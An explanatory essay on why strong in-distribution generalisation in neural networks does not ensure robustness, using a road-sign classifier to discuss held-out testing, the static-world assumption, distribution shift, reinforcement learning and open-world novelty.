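# Why good generalisation in large neural networks does not guarantee robustness to new situations

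## Background: how neural networks are trained and tested

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the thing in the photograph. Engineers start with a general-purpose formula that has a very large number of adjustable settings, and a computer tunes those settings on examples until the outputs are right, so nobody writes the rules by hand. Most current artificial intelligence, including chatbots, works this way. Engineers then test the finished network on examples that were not used in the tuning, and they call success on those examples generalisation. Robustness to new situations means succeeding, or failing without great harm, in situations nobody anticipated. Large networks generalise very well, but that alone does not make them robust, for reasons that begin with how they are trained and tested.

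Suppose a team wants a car's camera to recognise road signs. The team takes 12,000 photographs around one country, each showing a single sign, and labels each with one of 40 sign types ("stop", "no overtaking" and so on). It sets aside 2,000 photographs at random and trains a network on the other 10,000. This set-up is ordinary. The standard German road-sign benchmark has 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images of 43 sign types, according to *MicronNet* (2018).

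### Weights, loss and training

A computer stores each road-sign photograph as a list of 6,912 numbers, three colour values for each of its 48 by 48 pixels. The network's first layer multiplies these numbers by other numbers, called weights, and adds up the products. It then applies a simple operation to each sum, such as replacing negative sums with zero, and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer produces 40 numbers, one per sign type, and a final step converts them into probabilities that add up to one. The network's answer is the sign type with the highest probability.

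The network is a function that takes a photograph and returns 40 probabilities. Changing the weights gives a different function. Two of the best-scoring networks on the German benchmark have about 14 million and 23 million weights. In image networks, the early layers often learn to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into more complex patterns, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. Nobody programs the edge detectors, which emerge from training.

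Training needs a measure of how wrong an output is, and that measure is the loss. For a task like this one, the usual loss on a photograph is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the network gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 and the sign is a stop sign, the loss is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.01 the loss is 4.6. Before training, when the weights are random, each of the 40 types gets something like one chance in 40, for a loss of about 3.7. The quantity that training lowers is the average:

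training loss = average of −log(probability of the correct label) over the 10,000 photographs

For each weight, calculus gives the direction in which a small change would reduce this average. The computer takes a small batch of photographs, say 100, works out these directions for all the weights, moves each weight slightly in its direction, and goes on to the next batch. A hundred batches make one pass through the collection, and a few dozen passes are usually enough. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent. It uses only the 10,000 photographs and their labels, so a sign that appears in none of them has no effect on any weight.

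### The held-out test

A low training loss alone is weak evidence that the network can label new photographs, since a program that simply stored all 10,000 photographs with their labels would have a perfect loss. This is why the team set aside 2,000 photographs. It now runs the network on them, with the weights fixed, and counts the correct answers. If the network gets 1,960 right, its test score is 98%. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls this division into training and test sets the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Developers may do whatever they like with the training set, and the resulting models are ranked by their scores on the test set.

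The 98% score estimates how often the classifier would be right on new photographs from the same source as the training examples. That source produces some signs often and others rarely, mostly in daylight, sometimes in rain, and occasionally with a branch in the way. Statisticians call the set of probabilities for all these possibilities a distribution, and the one behind the training examples is the training distribution. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) defines a classifier's true risk in the standard way, as the probability that it mislabels a case picked at random from that distribution. Nobody can compute the true risk, because nobody knows the distribution, but 2,000 random photographs give a good estimate of it. If the classifier labels 98% of them correctly, its true accuracy is, with 95% confidence, within about 0.6 percentage points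 of that score. Such estimates have a formal guarantee as long as the new photographs come from the same source. Good performance on unseen cases from the training distribution is called in-distribution generalisation.

The estimate is easy to bias. If the team trains 200 networks and keeps whichever scores best on the 2,000 photographs, part of the winning score is luck. Hardt notes that whole research communities may overfit to their benchmarks in this way over the years. Careful teams therefore choose between networks on a third set of photographs and leave the test set until last. Near-copies can also inflate the score, because the network may be tested on almost the same picture it saw in training. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, enlarged their collection with blurred, rotated and brightened versions of existing pictures, so they kept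 each original and all its variants on the same side of the split.

With these precautions, the method has worked well. In 2012, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* reported a neural network that made half as many errors as people in recognising German traffic signs. By the time of *MicronNet*, the best networks had reached 99.7% accuracy, compared with 98.8% for people.

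### Why a good test score is an achievement

The imaginary team's network might easily have a million weights, which is 100 for every training photograph. With that many weights, it could memorise the whole collection, including the smudges, without learning anything about road signs. Experiments have shown that large networks can do this.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a network with 1.6 million weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. In one run, they replaced the training labels with random ones, so a picture of a cat might be labelled "truck". The network still reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures, but it scored 9.8% on the test pictures, about what blind guessing gets with ten classes. When the same network was trained by the same procedure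 on the true labels, it also reached 100% in training, and it got 86% of the test pictures right. Both runs omitted the usual techniques for discouraging memorisation, such as penalties on large weights. Adding those techniques improved the test score by a few points, but the network generalised without them.

When some of the labels were random, the network still fitted the training set perfectly every time, but its test errors rose steadily with the share of random labels. It learned whatever pattern remained and memorised the rest. If the road-sign team shuffled its 10,000 labels, its network could probably still reach a near-perfect training score while getting about one in 40 right on the test. A network can therefore fit its training set perfectly whether it generalises very well or not at all.

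Statisticians had good reason to expect large networks to do worse on test data than they do. In the traditional picture, test error follows a U-shaped curve as models become more flexible. A model with too little flexibility misses real patterns, one with too much fits the noise, and test error is lowest somewhere in between. Large networks follow this curve until they are just large enough to fit the training data perfectly. Past that size, as Sterkenburg and colleagues recount, test error falls again and can end up below the earlier minimum. This is called double descent.

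Many solutions fit the training data equally well, so something must lead training to the good ones. This is called inductive bias. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) thinks a mild bias towards simplicity accounts for most of the supposed mystery of why large networks generalise. The paper illustrates this by fitting points with a formula that can draw very wiggly curves but is penalised more heavily for using its wigglier terms. The formula draws a straight line if the points lie on one, because wiggles would add to the penalty without improving the fit, and it bends as much as it has to when the points lie on a complicated curve. Wilson also cites a long-standing mathematical bound, which says that the expected error on new cases is at most the training error plus a term that grows with the size of the compressed model and shrinks as the number of examples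 increases. The bound is informative even for some models with billions of weights.

Sterkenburg and colleagues are not satisfied by appeals to simplicity. They point out that the classical theorems connect good generalisation with a restricted class of models, and they know of no theorem that connects it with the simplicity of an individual model. That simplicity also depends on the language of description, because a rule that is short in one encoding can be long in another. Wilson's bound is sound, but it holds for any ranking of the possible functions that one fixes before seeing the data. Real photographs tend to suit functions near the top of a convenient ranking, but this is a fact about photographs that the theorem does not establish.

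Both sides assume that the new cases come from the same source as the old, and this assumption matters more for robustness. Sterkenburg and colleagues call it a substantial assumption about the "uniformity of nature" and add that the puzzle of generalisation does not put it in question. A complete solution to the puzzle would explain why the network gets 1,960 of the 2,000 held-out photographs right, but it need not have any bearing on how the network performs on photographs from elsewhere.

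### Language models

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn from text in much the same way. The input is a stretch of text, the output is a probability for every word or word-piece that might come next, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave the one that actually came next. The text already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label the examples, and developers can use an immense number of them from across the internet. This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. Post-training makes the base model more useful. Developers train it on selected examples of good answers and also use reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn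 a reward and lowers that of outputs that earn a penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward reflects people's judgements of the answers. For mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check, such as whether the code runs correctly. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the weights then normally stay fixed while people use the model, until developers train it again.

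A language model can pick up a task from its input without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, demonstrated it at scale with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They put an instruction and typically 10 to 100 worked examples in front of a new case and had the model continue the text. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The road-sign classifier cannot use examples in this way, but a model that accepts both pictures and text could receive a page of a foreign highway code along with the photograph. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that in the standard building block of these models, processing an input with examples is mathematically equivalent to processing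 it without them after a small adjustment of the weights. It is less clear how far in-context learning extends beyond what the model learned in training. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task on the spot or recognises one from its training data. Dherin and colleagues describe models as learning patterns absent from training, while *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) notes that the ability depends crucially on the diversity and scale of the training data.

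### Signs from outside the collection

Suppose the car with the 98% network now crosses a border. In *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021) tested this situation under controlled conditions. They generated artificial photographs of 24 sign types, identical even in the pattern of the rain, except that one set had Austrian pictograms and another had German ones. Networks trained on the Austrian designs scored 98.9% on held-out Austrian images and 83.9% on German ones. Networks trained on the German designs scored 98.9% on German images and 82.0% on Austrian ones. Most sign types were still recognised well, and a few accounted for much of the loss. The German-trained networks recognised the Austrian version of one sign, a truck with a trailer, about once in 90 attempts. The scores on images from the training country,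 which were practically the same for both countries, did not reveal this weakness.

Training on a wider collection of images helps a great deal. Zhao and colleagues assembled more than a million images from around the world, covering 454 sign types, and trained networks with all the images from one region left out. On the German benchmark, with no German images in training, the 19 networks they compared scored between 90% and 95%. On Polish signs, a standard network scored 85%, and CLIP, which had learned from pictures paired with text, scored 97%. The Austrian experiment used different images and networks, so its figures are not directly comparable, but these results show that a trained network need not fail abroad.

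In both experiments, though, every test sign belonged to a type on the researchers' list, and real lists are incomplete. The standard German benchmark covers 43 types, while *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), a newer artificial collection, has 211. The imaginary team's network has 40 outputs, and their probabilities add up to one whatever the image shows. The network will therefore classify a forty-first type of sign as one of the 40, possibly with high confidence. The road may also be unfamiliar, for example when it is flooded or a police officer is waving traffic past a red light. Holding out more photographs would not help the team measure how the network handles such cases. With 200,000 instead of 2,000, the margin of error on the 98% would shrink from 0.6 points to 0.06, but if the source never produces the forty-first sign, none of the photographs would show it.

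## What the static-world assumption says and where it enters

The road-sign team can expect 98% accuracy in traffic only if traffic supplies the same mix of cases as the team's own collection did. Taking this for granted is the static-world assumption, and it fits on one line. Let D be the training distribution. Let D(t, f) be the distribution of the cases that a network f meets after it has been in use for a time t. The assumption is then:

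D(t, f) = D, for every time t and every network f

The static-world assumption combines three conditions. The cases the network first meets in use come from the training distribution, that distribution does not change over time, and using the network does not change it. Any of these can fail while the other two hold. A car sold in Austria with a network trained on German signs encounters a different distribution from the start, even if Austria never changes its signs. In Germany, the signs match the training distribution until the government introduces a new one. And if pranksters discover that a certain sticker makes these cars misread stop signs, they may start putting it on them, which they would have no reason to do if the network were not in use.

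D covers pairs of photograph and correct label, so the assumption also fixes what counts as a right answer. If a legislature changes a sign's meaning but keeps its design, D changes even though every photograph looks the same. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) treat such changes of goal as a separate source of trouble for systems in use, alongside outside changes, changes the system itself causes, and events absent from training.

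Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Open-world Machine Learning*, use a related term, the closed-world assumption, to mean that the environment is stationary and the model stays fixed after deployment. For classifiers, it normally also means that every test case belongs to one of the training categories. In their medical example, a model trained on existing lung data could not reliably recognise a newly emerged disease such as COVID-19.

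### What the assumption buys

In return for the assumption, the team gets a guarantee that needs almost no other information. Think of each test photograph as the toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with some fixed but unknown probability. That probability is the network's true error, and the share of wrong answers in the test is the measured error. Over many tosses the share settles near the probability, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far apart the two are likely to be. For n independent test cases and any margin ε:

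probability that measured and true error differ by more than ε ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, and solving for the margin gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 10,000 test cases, the margin is √(3.69 / 20,000), or about 0.0136, so the measured error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error, with 95% confidence. For the team's 2,000 photographs, the margin is 3 points. This is wider than the 0.6 points given earlier because Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the true error is, while the smaller figure relies on the network being rarely wrong.

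The formula does not depend on the number of weights, the number of sign types, the training method or what road signs look like. The same calculation works for a network of any size, and the team does not need to know D.

The team does need to fix the network before looking at the test cases, and the test cases must be independent draws from D. Statisticians call such draws independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Test cases can easily fail to be independent. Suppose the 10,000 test photographs show only 100 signs, each photographed 100 times, and the network gets either all the pictures of a given sign right or all of them wrong. The test then contains only 100 independent cases, and the margin grows from 1.4 points to almost 14.

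Identical distribution matters because all the tosses have to be of the same coin. Suppose the network has an error of 2% on the training distribution, but 5% of the cases it meets in use are novel, in the sense that they break an assumption built or trained into it. A flooded road or a sign of a forty-first type would count. Suppose also that it gets half of these wrong. Its error in use is:

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 50% = 1.9% + 2.5% = 4.4%

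In 10,000 cases the network now makes 440 mistakes instead of 200, and 250 of the 440 are on the 500 novel cases. No test on the old data shows this, however large the test is.

The 50% error rate on novel cases was an assumption, and the test result can't be used to estimate the real rate. The network's overall error would be 1.9% if it handled every novel case correctly and 6.9% if it failed on all of them. The bound doesn't cover novel cases, so it is not evidence that networks fail on them.

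### Supervised learning

In supervised learning, where every example comes with its correct answer, the assumption enters through both the training loss and the test. The loss is an average over the collected examples. Lowering it is a reasonable way to lower the error in use if those examples are a fair sample of the inputs the network will receive. The random split makes the test set a fair sample of the same collection.

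Researchers sometimes make the assumption true by shuffling their data, which *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes as "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us". The paper gives the example of MNIST, a popular benchmark derived from handwritten digits that the American standards institute NIST collected from different groups of writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST shuffled the digits so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. This made the test a better estimate of performance on that mix, but it also removed the chance to see how a network trained on one group of writers performs on another.

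The alternative is to split the data by source, as in the traffic-sign experiment that left out all the images from one region at a time. The resulting scores are better evidence of how a model will perform in a new region, but Hoeffding's inequality no longer provides a guarantee, because the next region isn't a random draw from the same pool.

### Language models

Pre-training a language model involves the same averaging on a much larger scale. *TiMoE* (2025) describes standard pre-training as indiscriminately merging text from all periods into a single model. Developers also tend to test on a random sample of the same text. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) explains this choice for five text collections. Wikipedia comes sorted by page creation date, so training on the first part and testing on the rest would mean training and testing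 on different distributions. The researchers shuffled the documents in all five collections before splitting them. In the three collections for which they report a comparison, single words and word-pieces had almost identical frequencies in the two halves.

This was a sound choice for measuring how the loss falls as models grow. But the text itself changes over time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) examined three large web collections reaching back to 2013 and found that documents had become longer and their text more compressible. Some of these trends began well before chatbots started filling the web with text.

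Most documents also reach the model without a date. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 sentences naming the head of some company, 800 with the previous head and 200 with the current one, and nothing in the wording distinguishes them. The loss is lowest when the model gives the previous head a probability of 0.8 and the current one 0.2, even though only the second name is correct today. *MAPLE* (2026), a study of training with information about each text's source, makes the same point with the question of who is president, where a publication date would let a model separate the answers by period. Web addresses and similar clues are lost when developers reduce their collections to plain text. The dates can often be recovered, though. *DatedGPT* (2026) trained twelve models, each on text from before a strict cut-off in a different year from 2013 to 2024.

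Training in date order did not fix the problem when Zhao and Zhu (2026) tried it with invented biographies in *Specialists Learn Faster*. Each of 25,000 imaginary people had a fixed birthday and birth city, a university and field of study that changed a few times, and an employer that changed more often between 2000 and 2024. One set of models was trained on the records in random order, and another on each person's records from earliest to latest. When the records included the year, the models trained in random order answered questions about all periods well. The models trained in date order answered well about the years they had just been trained on and poorly about the rest, and this pattern repeated with every pass through the data.

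The difference arises because, in date order, a person's employer is nearly always the same as in the previous record, so the year hardly helps to predict it and training does little to make the model use the year. In random order, records from 2004 and 2021 appear close together with different employers, and only the year distinguishes them. However, models trained in date order needed 27% to 58% fewer steps to learn a new fact later. The models were small and the data artificial, but the experiment suggests that shuffling protects old knowledge that a model would otherwise lose.

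### Reinforcement learning

A classifier's answer does not affect the next photograph, but a driver's action does affect what the driver sees next. Reinforcement learning is for problems of this second kind, and its standard mathematical description is the Markov decision process. This has five ingredients:

- a set S of states, such as the positions and speeds of a car and everything around it
- a set A of actions, such as braking or steering left
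- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a reward R(s, a), a number for how good it is to take action a in state s
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of later rewards

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the aim is to find the one with the highest expected return:

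return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

This framework drops only part of the condition that use has no effect. The agent's actions change the state, but P and R stay the same whatever the agent does and however long it runs. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system that changes its users' tastes. Unless the designers included those tastes in the state, the same recommendation will have different effects next year, and the process they wrote down will no longer describe the users. The standard set-up also assumes that P and R are the same in use as in training, which is the same-distribution condition again.

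Most reinforcement learning runs in episodes. A game ends, or a robot reaches its goal, and the agent starts again. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that typical algorithms go through thousands or millions of such trials and implicitly rely on something to reset the environment before each one. Resets are useful for the same reason as a random test set. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Bowling and Elelimy, 2025) notes that, for a fixed policy, each episode's return is an independent draw from the same distribution, so averaging many of them gives a reliable score. The real world can't be reset. The paper's example is that readers can never return to the state they were in before reading the sentence in front of them.

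The discount factor γ keeps the sum of rewards finite when there is no final step. In practice, it also limits how far ahead the agent's actions count. With γ = 0.99, a common value, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of 0.99^1,000, or about 0.00004, so a loss of 10,000 points at that distance counts for less than half a point now. An agent that makes ten decisions a second covers 1,000 steps in under two minutes. Raising γ to 0.9999 increases the weight at 1,000 steps to 0.90, but at 100,000 steps, which the agent reaches in less than three hours, the weight is only about 0.00005.

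An episodic problem with a fixed number of steps needs no discounting. Every reward within the episode can count fully, and nothing after the last step counts. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out versions both with and without discounting.

### Human feedback

To train a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers choose a range of tasks, collect people's preferences between possible answers, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The language model then learns to produce answers the reward model scores highly. The chosen tasks serve as a proxy for everything users will later ask. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, doubt that anyone could list in advance every kind of task people will bring to a widely used model.

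The reward model also has a static-world problem, which starts before the chatbot has any users. It learns from people's comparisons of answers from one version of the language model. Its scores are then used to train the language model, which changes the answers, so the reward model has to score answers unlike those it learned from. Lehman and colleagues conjecture that reward models may fail to recognise a correct answer if it is creative enough, and they propose testing this with answers that are unusual but objectively right.

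### The critique of the formalism

Lehman and colleagues wrote the fullest critique of these assumptions. They argue that reinforcement learning, and machine learning more widely, leaves out Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty about outcomes that can't be given well-founded probabilities. They think each simplification is reasonable alone. But together the simplifications describe a world in which nothing truly unforeseen can happen, and researchers who work with that description long enough may stop noticing what it omits.

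Several of their examples concern time. A robot may finish its task slightly faster by wearing out its motors. Training rewards the faster movement because the wear is negligible within one episode and the simulator starts each episode with fresh motors. On a real robot, the wear adds up. Algorithms that learn from stored experience also mix old and recent episodes in one batch, without recording which mistakes came early and which came late. A rare disaster can disappear among thousands of ordinary steps, whereas a child learns not to touch a hot stove after doing it once.

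A known alternative to discounting is to maximise the average reward per step over an unlimited time. Lehman and colleagues object that the theory behind this usually requires ergodicity, which they take to rule out mistakes from which the agent can never recover, and these are the mistakes that matter most for a car or a power station.

They also criticise using expected reward as the goal. If two taxi firms both take 40 minutes on average, but one varies by up to 5 minutes either way and the other by up to 20, an agent that maximises expected reward rates them equally. Some algorithms penalise variation, but they can only use the variation in the training environment. Training also usually involves a single agent, whereas a manufacturer may put the same policy into hundreds of cars, and one unusual weather front could then make them all fail on the same day. Even if the average error were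 exactly as measured, the consequences could be much worse than if the same number of failures were scattered.

Lehman and colleagues themselves raise the most natural reply, that researchers have been relaxing the Markov decision process for decades. In a partially observable version, the agent sees only part of the state and has to infer the rest. A car could treat "which country's rules apply here" as a hidden part of the state and infer it from the first few signs. Designers can handle a good deal of change this way, including roadworks, seasons and worn brakes, because a world that changes in known ways is still a fixed process once the changes are part of the state. In a bounded-parameter version, designers give ranges instead of exact probabilities and rewards. They might specify that braking on a wet road works between 90% and 99% of the time, and look for a policy that does well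 across the whole range.

This reply still requires somebody to write down what might vary, and by how much. Specifying a range for the brakes does not help a car respond to a police officer directing traffic if no state in the model contains a police officer. Meta-learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly, moves the problem to the choice of tasks. The critique therefore seems right about how people use the formalism, but it is less convincing as a claim about what mathematics can express.

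Bowling and Elelimy agree that partial observability alone would not solve the problem, and they propose a history process instead. In this process, the probabilities for the next observation may depend on everything that has happened so far, with no resets, recurring states or fixed transition rules. It can describe almost any sequence of surprises, but there may be no best policy for an agent to converge on. They therefore judge an agent by how much better it would have done with some other policy in the situations it met. They concede that this measure cannot rank two agents, since each will have met different situations. It therefore lacks the comparable scores that were a large part of what the static-world assumption provided.

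### A convenience or a belief

Researchers can make the static-world assumption without believing that the world stands still. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Which distribution were you sampled from?*, observe that researchers routinely write that their data come independently from a true distribution while knowing that this is an idealisation. The idealisation is a good one for roulette wheels and random-number generators, but they think it is misleading for loan applications. Suppose only three people among millions share a particular combination of high income and other favourable attributes, and two of them happened to default. The "true" probability of default for such people, taken literally, is then two in three, and no sensible lender would want a model to learn that.

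They also show that much of the theory still holds without the idealisation. Consider every possible way of choosing a training set from a finite pool of cases. If the training set is large enough relative to the flexibility of the models, then for the great majority of choices a model's error on the chosen cases is close to its error on the remaining ones. This result comes from counting the possible choices and assumes no probability distribution. It applies to the future only if future cases are in the pool and the choice actually made is a typical one. When the training set is everything before today and the rest is everything after, the choice is determined by date and may be very untypical. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2026), the paper's later version, goes further and calls talk of true distributions harmful in social settings.

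Shuffling has a similarly practical origin. According to *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026), machine learning adopted it from classical statistics because each random batch gives, on average, the right direction for lowering the loss on the whole collection, which makes proofs tractable and training predictable. Researchers had shown that shuffling was sufficient, but not that it was best. In LeDoux's experiment on a problem in modular arithmetic, networks that saw the examples in one of two fixed orders reached 99.5% test accuracy, while a network that saw the same examples reshuffled each time reached 0.3%. A third fixed order prevented learning altogether. This was a single artificial task, so the results are far from showing that developers should stop shuffling web data.

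In some uses the assumption is true. Behdin and colleagues mention a draughts program that has provably solved the game, so further learning could not improve its results. Elsewhere, engineers who retrain a model when its performance drops are not assuming that the world is static, but their belief that it changes does not enter the calculation that sets the weights, even if they know that a new road sign is coming next spring.

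## How the world met in use can differ from the training data

For the team's network, a distribution shift could be mild, such as a rainy month, or drastic, such as a new road sign in the spring. Researchers classify these shifts by which part of the distribution changes.

Let x be a photograph and y its correct label. The probability of meeting the two together splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

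Here P(x) is how often a photograph like x turns up, and P(y | x) is the probability that y is the right label for it. P(y) is how common a sign type is, and P(x | y) describes what signs of that type look like. Under the static-world assumption, all four are the same in training and in use. The shifts below are ordered from mild to severe by how much of the original description of the world still holds. A shift's place on this scale does not determine whether it causes harm, and even a mild one can kill someone.

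### New proportions and new meanings

In a covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency but their correct labels stay the same:

P_use(x) ≠ P_train(x), while P_use(y | x) = P_train(y | x)

Suppose 10% of the team's photographs show signs at night, and the network gets 99% of the daytime ones right and 90% of the night-time ones. Its test accuracy is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 90% = 98.1%. A delivery company buys the cars and does 80% of its driving at night. Accuracy falls to 0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 90% = 91.8%, so the error rate more than quadruples although no sign has changed. The team could have predicted this from its old test by giving each photograph the weight P_use(x) / P_train(x), which is 8 for night-time pictures and about 0.22 for daytime ones.

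In a label shift, the sign types change in frequency but each type looks the same as before:

P_use(y) ≠ P_train(y), while P_use(x | y) = P_train(x | y)

Suppose a blurred photograph could equally well show a "30" or an "80" sign. If "30" signs were three times as common as "80" signs in the training data, the network should give "30" a probability of 0.75. On a motorway where nine in ten of these signs are "80", the probability of "30" should be 0.1. The team can again correct this simply, by multiplying each output by the ratio of the sign's new frequency to its old one and rescaling the results to add up to one.

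Concept shift changes the right answer itself:

P_use(y | x) ≠ P_train(y | x)

A red ring around the number 50 means 50 kilometres an hour in Germany and 50 miles an hour, or about 80 kilometres an hour, in Britain. A network trained in Britain would let a car drive at 80 kilometres an hour in a German 50 zone. Unlabelled German photographs would not reveal the mistake, however many there were, because the sign looks the same in both countries. If the network also received the car's location, the relation between input and label would be the same everywhere, and only the mix of locations would have changed. How the change is classified therefore depends partly on what the designers count as the input.

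In all these cases, the photographs and labels come from the original lists, and only the numbers attached to them differ. A cautious designer can allow for a range of numbers, as in the bounded-parameter decision process.

### Inputs, classes and rules that were never on the list

The weighting trick stops working when use supplies inputs outside the support of the training distribution:

P_train(x) = 0, while P_use(x) > 0

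If the team took all its photographs by day, the weight for a night-time picture has a denominator of zero, and the test set contains no night-time pictures to apply it to. The strict definition of "support", the set of inputs with nonzero probability, is hard to apply to photographs. Each photograph contains 6,912 numbers, so almost every new one is an image the camera has never produced before, and a little random camera noise would give nearly any picture some minute probability. "Out-of-distribution" therefore also covers inputs that the training distribution produces very rarely.

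In a toy example from *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024) fitted standard methods to points along a patterned curve with a wide gap in the middle. A small neural network had a mean squared error of about 0.01 on new points from the parts of the curve covered by the training data, and about 0.29 inside the gap. For a method built from decision trees, the error rose from 0.01 to 0.42. The researchers think a person would easily fill in the pattern. They note that a program searching for a short formula would also succeed here, although such searches become impractical with many inputs. Whether a method failed in the gap therefore depended on its inductive bias as well as on the missing data.

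New classes are a bigger change, because the correct label is missing from the network's list. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the set of unknown classes is unbounded. The road-sign team could add a forty-first output meaning "none of these", which would let the network assign a probability to a sign being unknown. But the team would have to train that output on examples of signs outside the original forty, and it can only collect signs that somebody already knows about. Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs try to overcome this limitation.

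New rules and new agents can make a system fail even when it recognises every object correctly. A self-driving car may identify a police officer as a person and the traffic light as red, but not know that the officer's wave overrides the light. In terms of a Markov decision process, the states, actions, transition probabilities or rewards have changed. Samothrakis and colleagues define a "game of Knightian uncertainty" as one in which any of these can change abruptly at any moment, so the player doesn't know which games are possible, let alone which one is in progress. Their example is a chess match in which the rook suddenly starts moving like a bishop.

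Probabilities over a known list can cover the strange photograph, because the designer can describe every possible photograph as a grid of pixel values, even if the data give no guidance on how to label most of them. They are not enough for the forty-first sign, because nobody can list all future signs, or all future road users and what they will do.

### Open worlds and novelty

An open world is one in which such unlisted things can appear. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) defines an open-world AI system as one that must cope with sudden, unannounced changes that make it perform worse and that its designers did not anticipate or its training data did not cover. The system must detect the change, work out what kind it is and adapt, all with little time and experience. This definition excludes the usual practice with self-driving cars, in which a company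 gathers data from its fleet, retrains the model and sends out a new version, because the developers do the adapting.

Much of this vocabulary comes from SAIL-ON, a programme that the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2019 to 2023. According to *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), the programme counted something as novel if it broke an explicit or implicit assumption. On this definition, a stop sign the network has never seen is not novel if it looks and works like other stop signs. The programme also sorted novelties into eight levels. The chess examples below are from Holder and colleagues.

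| Level | Change in chess | Comparable change on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns | A new type of sign appears |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening strategy | Delivery robots start using the carriageway |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move | Buses begin to pull out without signalling |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting squares | A city moves its traffic lights to the far side of junctions |
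| Interactions | Capturing a piece also costs the player one | Drivers start giving way to anyone who flashes their headlights |
| Environment | All pieces shift forward one square every three turns | The country switches to driving on the other side |
| Goals | A player must capture one piece of each type to win | Some drivers try to make the car stop instead of trying to pass it |
| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay | A flood covers the road |

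Chadwick, Chao and colleagues (2023) present an earlier version in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, with "rules" as the sixth level. They warn that novelties at higher levels are not necessarily harder, and that some novelties fit more than one level. Holder and colleagues report that the programme found no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance.

*A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) turned the eight levels into formal tests. It separates changes in how the world works from changes in which situations arise and in how an agent's performance is scored. For example, ice that halves the grip of the tyres changes how the world works, while a month in which more journeys start in fog changes which situations arise.

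SAIL-ON's experiments kept the novelties secret from the ten teams that built the agents. An agent first handled ordinary cases, and at some unannounced point the evaluators introduced a novelty. One of the measures was:

reaction performance = agent's performance after the novelty / baseline's performance before it

The baseline was a good conventional agent with no means of handling novelty. If it won 80% of its games before the change and the test agent won 60% afterwards, the score would be 0.75. Some agents that could not adapt at all still did well, because their methods did not depend on whatever had changed. Good performance after a novelty did not depend directly on detecting it accurately, and identifying the type of novelty did not significantly help agents adapt. Similarly, a car that keeps a long distance from everything in front of it may be robust to delivery robots without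 detecting that they are new.

Gamage and colleagues tested agents in a version of the game Angry Birds and found that people far outperformed them. They combined eight novelties, one from each level, with five physical situations such as rolling and sliding, and designed the tasks so that solving them required dealing with the novelty. Some of the 11 agents did well on normal tasks but much worse on novel ones, and those that adapted typically did so more slowly than people. The agents were game-playing programs from 2023 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

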